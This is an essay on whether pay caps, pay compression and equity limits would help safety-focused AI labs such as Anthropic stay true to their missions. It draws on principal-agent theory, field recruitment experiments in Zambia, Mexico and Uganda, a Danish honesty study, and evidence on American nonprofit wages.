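# Would compensation limits keep safety-focused AI labs faithful to their missions?

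## What a compensation limit is and how it could affect a mission

A compensation limit is any rule that holds pay below what an employer would otherwise offer. Charities, government agencies, cooperatives and banks have all worked under such rules, some by choice and some by law. The idea has now come up for AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest, were founded with the stated aim of making AI safe or beneficial, and both now offer technical staff pay that few other employers can match.

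People who favour a limit expect lower pay to attract staff who care about the lab's mission and deter those who come for the money. Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue along these lines in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad*, a *Nature* essay in which they want scientific institutions to build collaborative, mission-driven structures and stop chasing top talent with enormous offers. Opponents commonly reply that a lab that pays less will lose its best people to less careful competitors. Both sides are predicting how workers respond to pay, which economists have studied for more than forty years, mostly with hospitals, schools and charities in mind.

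### Kinds of limit

The bluntest kind of compensation limit is a pay cap, which sets a maximum, either as a sum of money or as a ratio between the highest and lowest pay in the organization. Under a ratio, the highest pay can still rise if the lowest pay rises with it. Pay compression is a narrow spread of pay, so that the most sought-after staff earn little more than the rest. It doesn't require a written maximum, and it can exist even where average pay is generous.

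Under level-based pay, an employer assigns each person a grade, pays according to that grade, and refuses to negotiate or match outside offers. Anthropic is an example. In the summer of 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told all staff that the company would not compromise its pay principles when individuals received offers from companies like Meta, some of them in nine figures (Shibu, 2025, *'We Don't Negotiate'*). Whether this counts as a limit depends on how high the grades are. Built In, a site about technology employers, describes Anthropic's pay as top-of-market for many technical roles, so the rule limits pay only for the few people whom a competitor would pay far above their grade.

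Other limits apply to equity, meaning shares, options or similar rights whose value rises and falls with the company's. An employer can grant less equity, cap the gain on it, restrict when staff may sell it, or lengthen the vesting period over which they come to own it. Finally, people can commit to giving away pay. Anthropic's seven cofounders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, as Fore (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*. The company also matches employees' donations of equity one for one, up to a quarter of their grant. This match is a limit only in a loose sense, since it raises the total reward for anyone who gives, but it makes the job more attractive to people who want to give than to others.

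### What counts as faithful to a mission

A mission statement is of little use for testing whether a lab is faithful to its mission. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Nonprofit Enterprise*, quote Anthropic's as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". An executive could use those words to defend almost any decision, including opposite ones.

A company's conduct is better evidence, especially when it keeps a safety commitment that requires it to delay a product, turn down a contract or give up a lead. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible, includes a summary of one critic's case that Anthropic's leaders broke or quietly walked back key safety commitments. Outsiders can check whether the critic is right by comparing the company's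 dated, written commitments with what it did afterward.

Staff who object or resign are a second kind of evidence, but one that is harder to interpret. The Next Web, a technology news site, reported in 2026 that more than 1,300 employees of AI labs had signed a letter warning that development could outrun control. A company where nobody protests may be behaving well, or it may have hired people who do not mind. It also matters whether a board, trustees or a regulator has the power and the will to overrule the leaders. The same critic of Anthropic doubts that its governance would hold under real pressure, though this is hard to settle in advance.

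A compensation limit could affect a lab's mission in four ways. It changes who joins, may change how existing staff think and work, and sends the people it deters to other employers. If it covers equity, it also changes what staff stand to lose if the company slows down. Advocates of limits mostly focus on who joins, and critics on where the deterred people go.

### The selection argument, from Hansmann to Besley and Ghatak

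In 1980 the legal scholar Henry Hansmann explained why nonprofits exist by pointing to the rule that bars them from distributing a surplus to owners. The rule reassures customers who cannot judge the quality of what they buy. It also reassures workers. *The Moral High Ground* (2007), a study of Canadian nonprofit directors, recounts the argument that people who care about a cause will work for less if they know that the money they forgo goes back into the cause. After Hansmann, the economist Anne Preston treated this forgone pay as a donation of labor.

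The Canadian study gives an idea of the size of such gifts. The 377 executive directors in it earned $51,400 on average and thought they would earn $22,600 more in a comparable job at a for-profit firm. They stayed anyway, which suggests that something about the work was worth at least the difference to them. But the difference is the directors' own guess, and only 17% of the organizations surveyed responded.

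Hansmann's reasoning doesn't fully fit an AI lab with shareholders, because a worker who accepts lower pay there gives part of the money saved to the shareholders. *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) proposes that purpose explains the success of nonprofit enterprises better than Hansmann's account of uninformed customers, since applicants, for instance, can now learn a great deal about universities from rankings. If purpose is enough, a company with shareholders can also receive labor donations, as long as its staff believe in the purpose.

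Femida Handy and Eliakim Katz (1998) argued that a nonprofit attracts committed managers when it combines lower money wages with benefits specific to the institution, such as autonomy, flexible hours, security or the chance to develop skills. In their account, low pay alone is not enough, because a poor overall offer repels able people whether or not they care about the cause. The whole package must be competitive, and its non-monetary part attracts those who value it. DeVaro, Maxwell and Morita (2016) found a pattern of this kind among Californian employers. Nonprofits paid lower wages than for-profit firms, by a margin that grew with skill, and more often provided training and benefits. At an AI lab, the specific benefit might be computing power and free time for safety research, which would matter little to anyone who does not want to do that research.

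The standard formal treatment is by the economists Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak. Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, imagine an employer who needs one worker for a project that either succeeds or fails. The worker chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, which is also the probability of success, and effort costs the worker *e*²/2. The employer cannot observe effort, so it pays a low fixed wage *f* and a bonus *b* if the project succeeds. A motivated worker gains a further benefit θ from success, over and above any money. The worker's best choice is then

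*e* = *b* + θ.

A unit of motivation raises effort as much as a unit of bonus and costs the employer nothing, so motivated workers receive smaller bonuses.

How much smaller depends on the outside option, the best the worker could do elsewhere, here written *u*. If *u* is low and the worker cares more about the project than the employer does, the best bonus is zero. If *u* is high, as it is for a sought-after AI researcher, the employer has to match it, and the bonus becomes

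*b* = √(2(*u* − *f*)) − θ.

Suppose that *u* is 0.18 and *f* is 0. The square root is then 0.6, so a worker with a motivation of 0.1 needs a bonus of 0.5, and one with a motivation of 0.4 needs only 0.2. Both supply an effort of 0.6. In this case the more motivated worker costs less and is no more productive, and the employer keeps the whole value of the motivation. Ghatak (2026), in *Incentives and Organizational Design with Motivated Agents*, a lecture on the current state of the theory, says the bonus "taxes away the agent's motivation payoff".

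Besley and Ghatak then let employers with different missions compete for workers. The only stable outcome pairs each worker with an employer who shares the worker's mission, because a well-matched pair produces more than a mismatched one and can always agree on better terms. When profit-seeking firms become more productive and offer workers more, mission-driven employers have to raise their pay too, although it stays below the market rate by the amount of the worker's motivation.

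The model gives only limited support to compensation limits because Besley and Ghatak assume that employers can see who is motivated and that all workers are equally able. In their model, low pay results from a good match between worker and employer. Advocates of a limit instead want to use low pay to identify motivated workers when employers can't see who is motivated. Ghatak lists this as an open question in his lecture, where he says that screening for people with both ability and motivation "may be tricky" if both vary and are hidden.

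### Who joins

Much of the difficulty shows up in a very simple rule. Let *p* be the pay a lab offers, *m* the worker's mission motivation, meaning the yearly sum that serving the lab's purpose is worth to the worker apart from pay, and *w* the best outside offer. The worker joins if

*p* + *m* ≥ *w*.

Put differently, the lowest pay that a worker will accept is *w* − *m*.

If everybody has the same outside offer, a compensation limit works as its advocates hope. Chen, Pesch and Wang (2020), in *Selection Benefits of Below-Market Pay in Social-Mission Organizations*, tested this case with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks. Each participant chose between an ordinary job that paid $1.00 and a similar job whose output served a social mission. The mission job paid $0.80 to some participants and $1.20 to others. Those who took it at $0.80 valued the mission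 significantly more than those who took it at $1.20. They also performed somewhat better, though this difference was only marginally significant. When the researchers assigned people to the two pay rates at random, both differences vanished, so the low rate had sorted people rather than changed them. When they repeated the original experiment with an additional mission job at $1.00, the low-paid group's performance advantage was clearer. In another experiment, people who had chosen the low-paid mission job also cooperated more with one another in a game where each player could gain by not cooperating.

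The paper notes that its result holds employees' outside opportunities constant. In the rule, *w* was $1.00 for everyone, so only people with an *m* of at least $0.20 had reason to take the job at $0.80. Candidates for an AI lab could earn vastly different amounts elsewhere. Four invented candidates illustrate the effect of these differences, with all sums in millions of dollars a year.

| Candidate | Outside offer *w* | Motivation *m* | Lowest pay accepted | Joins at 3.0 | Joins at 0.8 | Joins at 0.4 |
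|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | yes | yes | no |
| B | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | yes | yes | no |
| C | 3.0 | 0.1 | 2.9 | yes | no | no |
| D | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | yes | yes | yes |
| Average *m* of those who join | | | | 0.725 | 0.93 | 0.1 |

With a limit of $3 million a year, all four join. A limit of $0.8 million loses only C, an expert who cares little for the mission, and average motivation rises from 0.725 to 0.93. This is the kind of effect that advocates of limits predict. With a limit of $0.4 million, only D joins, and D is tied with C for least motivated. B would give up $2.5 million a year for the mission, but joining would mean giving up $2.6 million, so B goes elsewhere.

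C and D have the same motivation, but a limit keeps out C and not D, because D has no good outside offer to turn down. So a limit screens for motivation only among people with good outside offers. If the limit is too low, the lab loses the most committed expert and keeps people who came because nobody else would pay them as much.

A limit set as a share of each person's market pay has a different effect. If the lab paid everyone half of their outside offer, A, C and D would decline and only B would join, at 1.5. A proportional limit favors people who will give up a large fraction of their pay, and B will give up a much larger fraction than the others. Such a limit is hard to apply because the lab has to know what each candidate could earn elsewhere, and candidates have reason to exaggerate.

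*m* includes everything apart from pay that makes the job worth having, and not all of it is commitment to safety. Besley and Ghatak allow for workers attached to different missions, and a lab that tries to make AI safe also builds some of the most powerful AI in the world. Someone fascinated by building powerful AI but indifferent to safety may accept a large pay cut, so the limit does not separate the two motives. The rule also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to everyone. For a person who already earns several million, giving up a million probably hurts less than giving up $50,000 hurts a schoolteacher, so a large sacrifice in dollars may reflect only a modest commitment.

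### What pay does to people already there

The same rule also affects who stays, since outside offers change every year while a pay grade or cap may not. Pay might also change the people themselves. Some psychologists and economists think payment weakens a person's own motivation, an effect they call crowding out. If this effect is strong in AI labs, a limit would help even if the staff stayed the same. Besley and Ghatak (2005) left this effect out and treated motivation as fixed.

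A better-understood danger comes from contingent pay, which depends on doing a task or reaching a result. Suppose a researcher divides time between work that is easy to measure, such as raising a model's score on a test, and work that is hard to measure, such as looking for faults nobody has thought of. Ghatak's lecture shows that when the two compete for the same hours, a larger bonus for the first reduces effort on the second, even for a motivated worker. In a model by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, competition for talent pushes such bonuses up. This suggests limiting bonuses while leaving fixed salaries free to rise.

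Employees can also pick up a commitment to the mission from their colleagues. Ghatak describes recent work with Besley and Xu in which every new employee arrives caring only about money, and some come to care about the mission through contact with colleagues who already do. If the share of motivated staff starts high enough, the firm benefits from keeping to its mission permanently; otherwise, motivation dies out. The assumption about newcomers is deliberately harsh, but the result suggests that a lab has more reason to worry about who joins if it hires very quickly, because the people who would pass on the mission become a smaller part of the staff.

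### Where the people turned away go

Displacement is the movement of workers to other employers because of a compensation limit. It does harm only if the new employer is less careful than the lab and the worker adds to what that employer can do. If candidate C takes a job at a university, a hedge fund or an equally careful lab, the first condition isn't met. If a reckless competitor hires C but could have hired someone nearly as good, it gains little. The offers Meta made in 2025 suggest that Meta, at least, thought some individuals were very hard to replace, so the second condition probably holds for a small group of researchers. It is much less likely to hold for the larger number of engineers, lawyers and sales staff.

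B is the more troubling loss. A competitor that hires B gains an expert, but one who cares a great deal about safety and may argue for it there.

The lab also loses the work that B and C would have done, wherever they go instead. *Competition and Screening with Skilled and Motivated Workers* models a related problem, in which a firm with a mission and a profit-seeking firm compete for a worker whose ability and motivation are both hidden. If the firms' technology does not differ too much, workers sort themselves by motivation regardless of ability, and the motivated ones join the firm with the mission. If the gap is large, only the more efficient firm remains active. A limit that caused a lab to fall far behind technically could therefore eliminate the sorting it was meant to produce.

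### What staff with equity stand to lose

Ghatak's lecture also describes what he calls the mission integrity problem. A manager chooses between a commercial action and a pro-social one. The commercial action always brings a high profit and no social benefit. The pro-social action brings a lower profit and a social benefit that is large in some circumstances and small in others. Outsiders can see which action the manager takes, but only the manager knows the circumstances. A manager who cares only about money and holds any share of the profit will always take the commercial action and claim that the circumstances called for it.

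A lab deciding whether to delay a new model for more safety tests is in a similar position, since its own staff know best how worrying the early results are. A manager who holds a share *s* of the profit and values each unit of social benefit at θ will choose delay only when θ times the benefit exceeds *s* times the lost profit. A manager with a larger share must therefore care more about the social benefit to choose delay. Ghatak proposes appointing managers who care about the mission, but adds that a strongly motivated manager errs the other way, taking the pro-social action even when the commercial one would be better for society.

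Anthropic's employees held equity worth more than $270 billion at the close of its first day of trading, November 19, 2026 (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*). The average employee's stake was worth an estimated $40 million or more (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*). If a safety delay cut the share price by a tenth, the average employee would lose more than $4 million on paper, which is more than any candidate in the table earns in a year. A salary cap would not reduce that loss.

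Anthropic reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote on an anonymous forum that they answered honestly, saying it would not be a happy outcome, but others can give the answer they think the company wants. The Next Web's article argues more broadly that when every lab can pay millions, pay no longer distinguishes candidates and money cannot verify a belief in the mission. Accepting a lower offer at least costs the candidate money, unlike an interview answer.

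A lab could also limit equity without limiting total pay, by replacing some of the equity with cash. Staff would then lose less from a delay, and the lab could still pay enough to hire B and C, but it would have to find the money. Equity does give staff a financial reason to avoid a disaster that would ruin the company, although the share price would not reflect most of the harm to everybody else. Employees whose shares have not yet vested lose a lot of money if they resign in protest, whereas those who already own their shares and can sell them are rich enough to leave on principle.

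## Recruitment experiments in Zambia, Mexico and Uganda

Ordinary hiring records can't show whether higher pay attracts less committed people, because employers that pay more usually differ in other ways too. Between 2010 and 2012, economists working in Zambia, Mexico and Uganda avoided this problem by having an employer advertise the same job on different terms in different places, with the terms for each place chosen at random. Any difference between the two groups of applicants that is too large to be chance is then due to the terms. All three jobs involved community work in poor areas. In Zambia and Mexico, the more attractive terms drew more capable people with no visible loss of commitment, but in Uganda they discouraged committed people from applying.

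### Zambia: a career or a way to serve

In 2010 the Zambian government created a civil service post, the community health assistant, for remote areas where a typical health post had one or two staff. Assistants would visit households, give basic care and refer people to clinics. Church and charity volunteers had done much of this work before, and officials worried that civil servants would feel less attached to the community. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment designed around this worry.

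The researchers randomly divided Zambia's 48 participating districts into two equal groups. In one group, the recruitment poster presented the job as a step towards becoming a nurse or clinical officer, with a caption about boosting your career. In the other, the caption was "Want to serve your community?" and the poster listed benefits such as learning to prevent illness among family and neighbors. The required qualifications were the same on both posters, and neither gave a salary because the government had not yet set one.

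A career ladder can improve an organization's work by changing who applies and by giving whoever gets the job a reason to work harder. Ashraf and colleagues wanted to measure only the selection effect, so they gave everyone the same incentives once hired. All recruits trained together for a year, heard the same facts about promotion and received the same pay. As a check, the researchers gave each recruit 50 beans to divide among cards that named possible benefits of the job. On arrival, the people who had answered the career poster put 38% more weight on career prospects than the others. Twenty-two months later, the two groups divided their beans almost identically.

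One possible flaw in this design is that people who had joined to serve their neighbors might have been discouraged to learn that the job was a career post, and then worked less. If so, more of them should have quit, but only 4% dropped out during training and later departures were the same in both groups. The performance gap also stayed constant over three six-month periods, although Ashraf and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out a lasting loss of motivation.

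1,585 candidates came to interviews, where the researchers recorded their school exam results, ambitions and prosociality, meaning concern for other people's welfare. The prosociality score combined answers to two questions, which asked whether candidates expected to stay in the community and which picture of two overlapping circles, one for themselves and one for the community, fitted them best. Panels of local officials and residents then chose two candidates for each community.

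| | Career poster | Community poster |
|---|---|---|
| Exam score, all interviewed | 24.8 | 23.3 |
| Exam score, chosen by panels | 27.2 | 25.6 |
| Hoped for a higher-ranked post, all interviewed | 25% | 19% |
| Hoped for a higher-ranked post, chosen by panels | 36% | 25% |
| Prosociality, all interviewed | 2.34 | 2.51 |
| Prosociality, chosen by panels | 2.55 | 2.55 |

The career poster attracted applicants with better exam results and, on average, somewhat less concern for others (prosociality), though the difference in prosociality could easily be due to chance. That difference disappeared among the people the panels chose. The panels gave most weight to exam results. Having one of the top three exam scores raised a candidate's chance of selection by 15 to 19 percentage points, while ranking in the top three for prosociality raised it by only 3 to 7. The candidates with the best exam results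 were equally prosocial under both posters. The career poster's less prosocial applicants mostly had weaker results, so the panels rejected them.

The recruits started work in August 2012. Over the next 18 months, those from career-poster districts averaged 94 more household visits than the others, who averaged 319, a difference of 29%. They also organized about twice as many community meetings. They didn't work longer hours or cut visits short, and about two thirds of the extra visits were return visits to the same households. At clinics in their areas, births rose by 30% and infant polio vaccinations by 20%, relative to the other districts. Ashraf and colleagues note that performance pay for clinics in Rwanda had raised clinic births by 23%, so recruiting different people had about as large an effect on births as paying for results.

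The best-known finding concerns children's weight. Surveyors unconnected to the health workers visited 738 households and weighed the youngest child. In the community-poster areas, 21% of these children were underweight. The share was 5.3 percentage points lower in the career-poster areas. This is the 25% decrease that Ashraf and colleagues report. It is a comparison between places at one time, and it is less secure than the result for visits. If the posters had made no difference, the probability of a gap at least this large would be 6% or 11%, depending on the statistical method, compared with 3% for the visits. The evidence for better nutrition was stronger when the researchers combined the measurements of weight and arm size.

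The Zambian experiment varied how prominent the prospect of promotion was, not salaries. Every assistant started on about $290 a month, and an entry-level nurse earned $530. The nearest equivalent at an AI lab is a recruiting pitch about learning from excellent colleagues and rising quickly, which a lab could make while keeping a compensation limit. In Zambia, promotion also led to other jobs in health care, where an ambitious person could help more people. An ambitious person at an AI lab may rise fastest by making models more powerful, which does not necessarily make them safe.

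Recruitment does not always have effects this large. *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, a later study of public services that protect against contagious disease, reports that community monitoring and financial incentives made a difference but efforts to improve recruitment changed little.

### Marginal and average applicants

Better prospects can attract people who care less, but the best candidates in Zambia were no less caring. This can happen because marginal applicants, the people who apply only because the offer has improved, are a mixed group. An employer that chooses well can hire some of them and turn away the rest.

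Suppose a worker joins when pay plus motivation, meaning the value they place on serving the community, is at least as large as their outside offer. Suppose also that motivation is spread evenly between nothing and $5,000 a year and is unrelated to ability, and that abler people have better outside offers. At a salary of $6,000, people with an outside offer of $8,000 apply only if their motivation is worth at least $2,000, so their average motivation is $3,500. At a salary of $8,000, everyone with that outside offer applies, and the average drops to $2,500. Advocates of a compensation limit have this drop in mind.

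The effect is different at the top of the applicant pool. At a salary of $6,000, the most able applicant has an outside offer of $11,000 and the full $5,000 of motivation. At $8,000, the most able applicant has an outside offer of $13,000 and the same motivation. Raising the salary therefore gives an employer that hires from the top more able staff who are just as motivated, though an employer that hires at random from the pool may well end up with less motivated staff.

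Ashraf and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a more general model, provided three conditions hold. The job must benefit other people, and applicants must know this. The employer must be able to recognize ability. Most importantly, the job must reward ability less than other jobs do, since otherwise able people would apply whether or not they cared about helping others. Ashraf and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger where private firms pay highly for talent.

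An AI lab meets that last requirement if it pays its best researchers less than they could earn elsewhere, and its ablest applicants should then be among its most committed. If the lab instead matches every outside offer, able people have no reason to stay away, so applying is weak evidence of commitment. The same argument also favors setting the limit fairly high, because each increase short of the full market rate adds abler people at the top of the applicant pool who are just as committed.

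The traits the researchers measured in the Zambian recruits accounted for only 44% of the difference in household visits. The poster had attracted people who were more effective for reasons that neither an exam nor a questionnaire detected, so the employer could not have got the same result just by raising its entry requirements.

### Mexico: a higher salary

The Mexican experiment did vary salaries. In 2011 the federal government was hiring 350 community development agents for 167 of its poorest and most violent municipalities. The agents would find out what residents lacked and press for public services. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) reports that the program randomly assigned salaries to 106 recruitment sites. The job paid 5,000 pesos a month, then worth about $500, at 65 sites and 3,750 pesos at the other 41. Even the lower salary exceeded what about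 65% of local workers earned.

The 2,254 people who came to the screening sessions took a three-hour exam covering reasoning, personality and attitudes to public service. Sites with the higher salary drew about 26% more applicants, though this could be chance. The difference in applicant quality was clearer. Applicants at the higher-salary sites had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their previous jobs than those at the low-salary sites, who had averaged 3,480. They also scored half a point higher on a 12-point reasoning test, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and were more conscientious and emotionally stable.

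They also had more public-service motivation, measured by a standard questionnaire on matters such as compassion, social justice and self-sacrifice. The higher salary attracted more of the people with the highest scores. Dal Bó and colleagues found no difference on measures of integrity.

The earlier example predicts the opposite for the average applicant. Dal Bó and colleagues explain the difference by dropping the assumption that motivation is unrelated to ability. Suppose that more motivated people also have better outside offers, and that outside pay rises by more than one peso for each extra peso of motivation. One person has an outside offer of 3,000 pesos and motivation worth 1,000, and will work for 2,000. Another has an outside offer of 5,000 and motivation worth 2,000, and will work for 3,000. At a salary of 2,500 only the first person applies, and a raise to 3,000 also attracts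 the second, who is abler and more committed. Low pay in such a labor market attracts people like candidate D in the earlier table, who have little motivation and poor outside offers.

Higher pay also made it easier to fill the posts. The program excluded the lowest scorers on the reasoning test and offered jobs to the rest by lottery, within groups defined by salary and test score. Candidates at the higher salary were 35% more likely to end up in the job, largely because the program could more often reach them again after several weeks. Counting both applications and acceptances, Dal Bó and colleagues estimate that a 1% increase in pay raises the number of recruits by about 2%. Some people who had refused the job at 3,750 pesos accepted it when later offered 5,000.

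The evidence on motivation comes from a questionnaire that people filled in while applying for a job, and a better salary might give them more reason to flatter themselves. Dal Bó and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none. A more serious limit is that the experiment covered only recruitment, so unlike the Zambian records, it cannot show whether the more motivated applicants did better work. Only 14% of the applicants had a job at the time, which put them in a weak position. An AI researcher choosing between several employers is unlikely to respond to a 33% raise in the same way, and none of the Mexican applicants earned anywhere near the amount at which another million might stop mattering.

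### Uganda: pay as a signal

BRAC, a large development organization founded in Bangladesh, recruits women in Uganda as community health promoters. According to *Reducing Child Mortality in the Last Mile*, a study of the program's effects, promoters go door to door giving health advice and sending serious cases to a clinic. They also buy goods such as malaria drugs, soap and fortified food at wholesale prices and keep the profit on what they sell. The job is therefore part public service and part small business, and a newcomer can't easily tell which part matters more.

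Deserranno (2019) used this uncertainty in *Financial Incentives as Signals*. In 2012, when the job was new to the villages, recruiters told women in different places different figures for a promoter's earnings. The study covered 315 new microfinance groups, whose members take small loans. Deserranno tested how the figure changed 6,845 women's view of the job, and recorded which of another 4,863 women applied.

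The higher figures attracted 36% more applicants and made BRAC more likely to fill a vacancy. They also led women to believe that the job did less good for the community, and women with strong social motives became less likely to apply. Deserranno found that the most socially motivated promoters stayed longer and performed better, so this was a loss for BRAC. A BRAC University summary of the study gives a figure of 13 percentage points for this effect, but it is unclear whether that is a fall in the number of such candidates or a difference in how long they stayed.

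The explanation requires changing the joining rule, in which motivation has so far been unaffected by pay. In Uganda, what a woman thought the job was worth to her community depended on the advertised earnings. For example, a woman might value the job's social benefit at $20 a month if it looks like a service and $5 if it looks like a sales job. If raising the advertised earnings from $10 to $20 makes it look like a sales job, its total value to her falls from $30 to $25. If her time is worth $28 elsewhere, she applies only at the lower earnings. To a woman with no interest in the community, the job becomes worth $10 more.

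Some of the early departures in Uganda may have had little to do with social motives. Ashraf and colleagues point out that promoters there who earned less than they had expected were 14 percentage points more likely to leave within two years. High advertised earnings make this kind of disappointment more likely. A lab that advertises the value of its shares also risks disappointing the people it hires and losing them early.

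The research network J-PAL concludes in its summary, *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, that advertising higher wages may not always attract people who perform well. Pay is probably a weak signal of a big AI lab's purpose, because researchers have better evidence from reading its publications, using its products and talking to its staff. A new safety organization is closer to BRAC's position. If its first job advertisement offers pay in the millions, people who have never heard of it may reasonably conclude that it is another commercial lab.

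### Denmark: low pay and honest people

The strongest evidence that low pay can screen for character comes from a survey of Danish students. Denmark regularly ranks as the world's least corrupt country, and its government pays graduates less than private firms do. In *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019) asked whether honest people choose public service there and whether pay is part of the reason.

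Their 862 participants were students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen, who commonly go on to either government or business. Each student played 40 rounds of a guessing game online. In each round the student thought of a number from one to six, watched the computer roll a die, and then reported the number they had thought of. A correct guess earned 2 kroner, about 33 cents. Nobody could ever prove that a particular student had lied, but an honest player should be right only one time in six. A student who lies in a share *c* of the rounds will report a correct guess in 1/6 + (5/6)*c* of them, so the researchers could estimate *c* from the number of correct guesses *Y*:

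*c* = (6/5) × (*Y*/40 − 1/6).

A student who reported 20 correct guesses has an estimated cheat rate of 0.4. The average rate across students was 0.42. Roughly one student in six almost never cheated, and about one in five cheated nearly every time.

Students who ranked public administration among their top two career choices cheated 36% of the time, compared with 46% for other students. School grades were unrelated to either cheating or career choice. Students who called the wage an important feature of a job cheated more and were less interested in public service, while those who gave more to charity in another part of the survey cheated less and were more interested. Together these two measures accounted for 30% of the difference in honesty.

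The researchers then asked the students to choose between their favorite public job and their favorite private job at nine different pay gaps. When the private job paid 20,000 kroner (about $3,300) more a month, students who chose the public job had a cheat rate of 31%, compared with 43% for those who chose the private one. When the private job paid 5,000 kroner more, roughly the real gap in starting pay, the difference was 9 points. The difference shrank further as public pay rose, and it reversed once the public job paid at least 10,000 kroner more. Judging by these answers, higher government pay would attract more people who lie for money.

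The pay gaps were hypothetical, and students may answer differently when real money is involved. Barfort and colleagues could partly check this with 155 participants who had found jobs by the end of 2017. Their stated preferences predicted where they went to work, and the link between cheating and actual jobs was about as strong as in the survey, although the group was too small for statistical confidence. *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service in Denmark*, a 2015 version of the paper, also compared students within the same subject, and the honesty gap fell from 10 points to 4.5. Economics students cheated far more than the rest, so much of the sorting had happened before anyone looked for a job.

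*Public sector culture does not increase honest behavior* reports randomized trials in five countries that found no effect of workplace culture on honesty, which makes it more plausible that the difference in officials' honesty comes from who joins. But the pattern does not hold everywhere. Earlier research in India, which Barfort and colleagues cite, found that dishonest students were more likely to want government jobs. Governments in many poorer countries pay more than private employers do, and corrupt officials can earn extra income on top. The American Economic Association's *You can't buy honesty* (2019) therefore warns that cutting officials' pay in such countries may not help.

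Honesty of this kind matters to an AI lab because managers and regulators often depend on staff to report test results that would delay a product. A person who is dishonest to gain 33 cents may also be dishonest to gain shares worth millions. Behavior in dice games has also predicted real misconduct, including unjustified absence among Indian nurses. But an honest person may not care about AI safety, and the Danish students were choosing between first jobs whose pay differed by only hundreds of dollars a month.

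### Why the results differ

The Danish students had similar degrees and similar prospects, and those who cared most about money had better-paid alternatives. The more dishonest half chose finance as their favorite career from the survey's list more than twice as often as the more honest half did. Their situation was nearly the same as in the online experiment by Chen, Pesch and Wang, where everyone had the same alternative and low pay sorted people by motivation. In rural Zambia, by contrast, just over half of the people with the necessary schooling were out of work or working unpaid, so accepting low pay would have revealed little about the motivation of many of them.

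The effect of pay also depends on how the employer chooses among applicants. Zambian panels could pick the best applicants, so the less committed ones whom the career poster attracted did no harm. The Mexican program used a lottery after a simple test, so it would have suffered if the higher salary had lowered the average applicant's motivation. AI labs are closer to the Zambian panels, since they can test technical ability in detail. They find commitment much harder to test, and Anthropic's interviews about culture are one attempt to do so. The Zambian employer hardly needed such a test, because the ablest applicants were already committed. Interviews also can't help when committed people don't apply, which was BRAC's problem.

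The Zambian and Ugandan jobs were both new, but better prospects seem to have given different impressions of them. The chance of promotion within the health service probably made the Zambian post look like a serious job in medicine, while high earnings from selling soap and medicine made the Ugandan one look like a business. A well-paid job at an AI lab could give either impression, depending on whether the pay appears to come from the importance of the safety work or from selling the product.

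None of the three employers faced a competitor that could put a rejected applicant to harmful use. Zambian communities could hire only their own residents, so they could not take talent from one another, and the experiment could not detect displacement. AI labs compete for the same few hundred people, and the sums are much larger. If a researcher has an outside offer of $20 million a year and the lab will pay no more than $3 million, the researcher must value the job's other benefits at $17 million a year or more to accept. The Zambian reasoning holds only if some able people care enough to accept the lower pay, as candidate B in the earlier table did not at the lowest limit.

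## Pay in American and British nonprofits

Most people in the recruitment experiments had poor job alternatives. Nurses, lawyers and managers in rich countries can often choose between a nonprofit and a company, so their wages are a better guide to how much pay a well-qualified person will give up for a cause. About 7% of American employees worked for nonprofits in 2015, according to *Nonprofit Wages*, a research review by Hirsch, Macpherson and Preston (2017). Economists have compared nonprofit workers' pay with other workers' since the 1980s, and the apparent sacrifice has shrunk as the data have improved.

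### The American wage gap

Preston (1989), in *The Nonprofit Worker in a For-Profit World*, used two national datasets on workers to look for labor donation, the idea that people accept lower pay to support a nonprofit's mission. She estimated that managers and professionals earned about 18% less in nonprofits than in for-profit firms, and clerical and sales workers about 5% less. This pattern fits the idea, since a manager has more influence over what a charity achieves than a typist does.

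The surveys of the time did not ask whether an employer was a nonprofit, so Preston counted people as nonprofit workers if at least two thirds of the private-sector staff in their industry worked for nonprofits. This makes it hard to tell whether these workers earn less because of their employer or because their whole industry pays badly.

A raw pay gap between for-profits and nonprofits can be misleading because their staff do different jobs. Suppose that software jobs pay $100,000 and social care jobs pay $50,000, whoever the employer is. If 80% of for-profit staff work in software and 80% of nonprofit staff work in social care, the for-profit average is $90,000 and the nonprofit average is $60,000. The nonprofit average is a third lower, even though nobody took a pay cut to work for a nonprofit.

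The 1990 census asked about the type of employer. *Whither the Nonprofit Wage Differential* (Leete, 2001) used the answers of 4.1 million private-sector employees and found that nonprofit staff earned the same as comparable staff elsewhere, or slightly more. Within particular industries and occupations, it still found significant gaps in both directions. Many of its estimates divided employees into around 20,000 combinations of industry and occupation. Many of those combinations contain almost only one kind of employer, which leaves little to compare.

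Ruhm and Borkoski (2000), in *Compensation in the Nonprofit Sector*, reached a similar result with much cruder categories. They used a government survey of about 50,000 households from 1994 to 1998 and compared people aged 25 to 55 with the same education, age, sex, race and family status. Nonprofit staff earned 11% less a week. But seven industries, including hospitals, social services and religious organizations, contained 89% of nonprofit jobs and only 26% of all jobs. After they adjusted for those industries, the gap nearly disappeared, and after they also adjusted for working hours, nonprofit staff earned 1% more.

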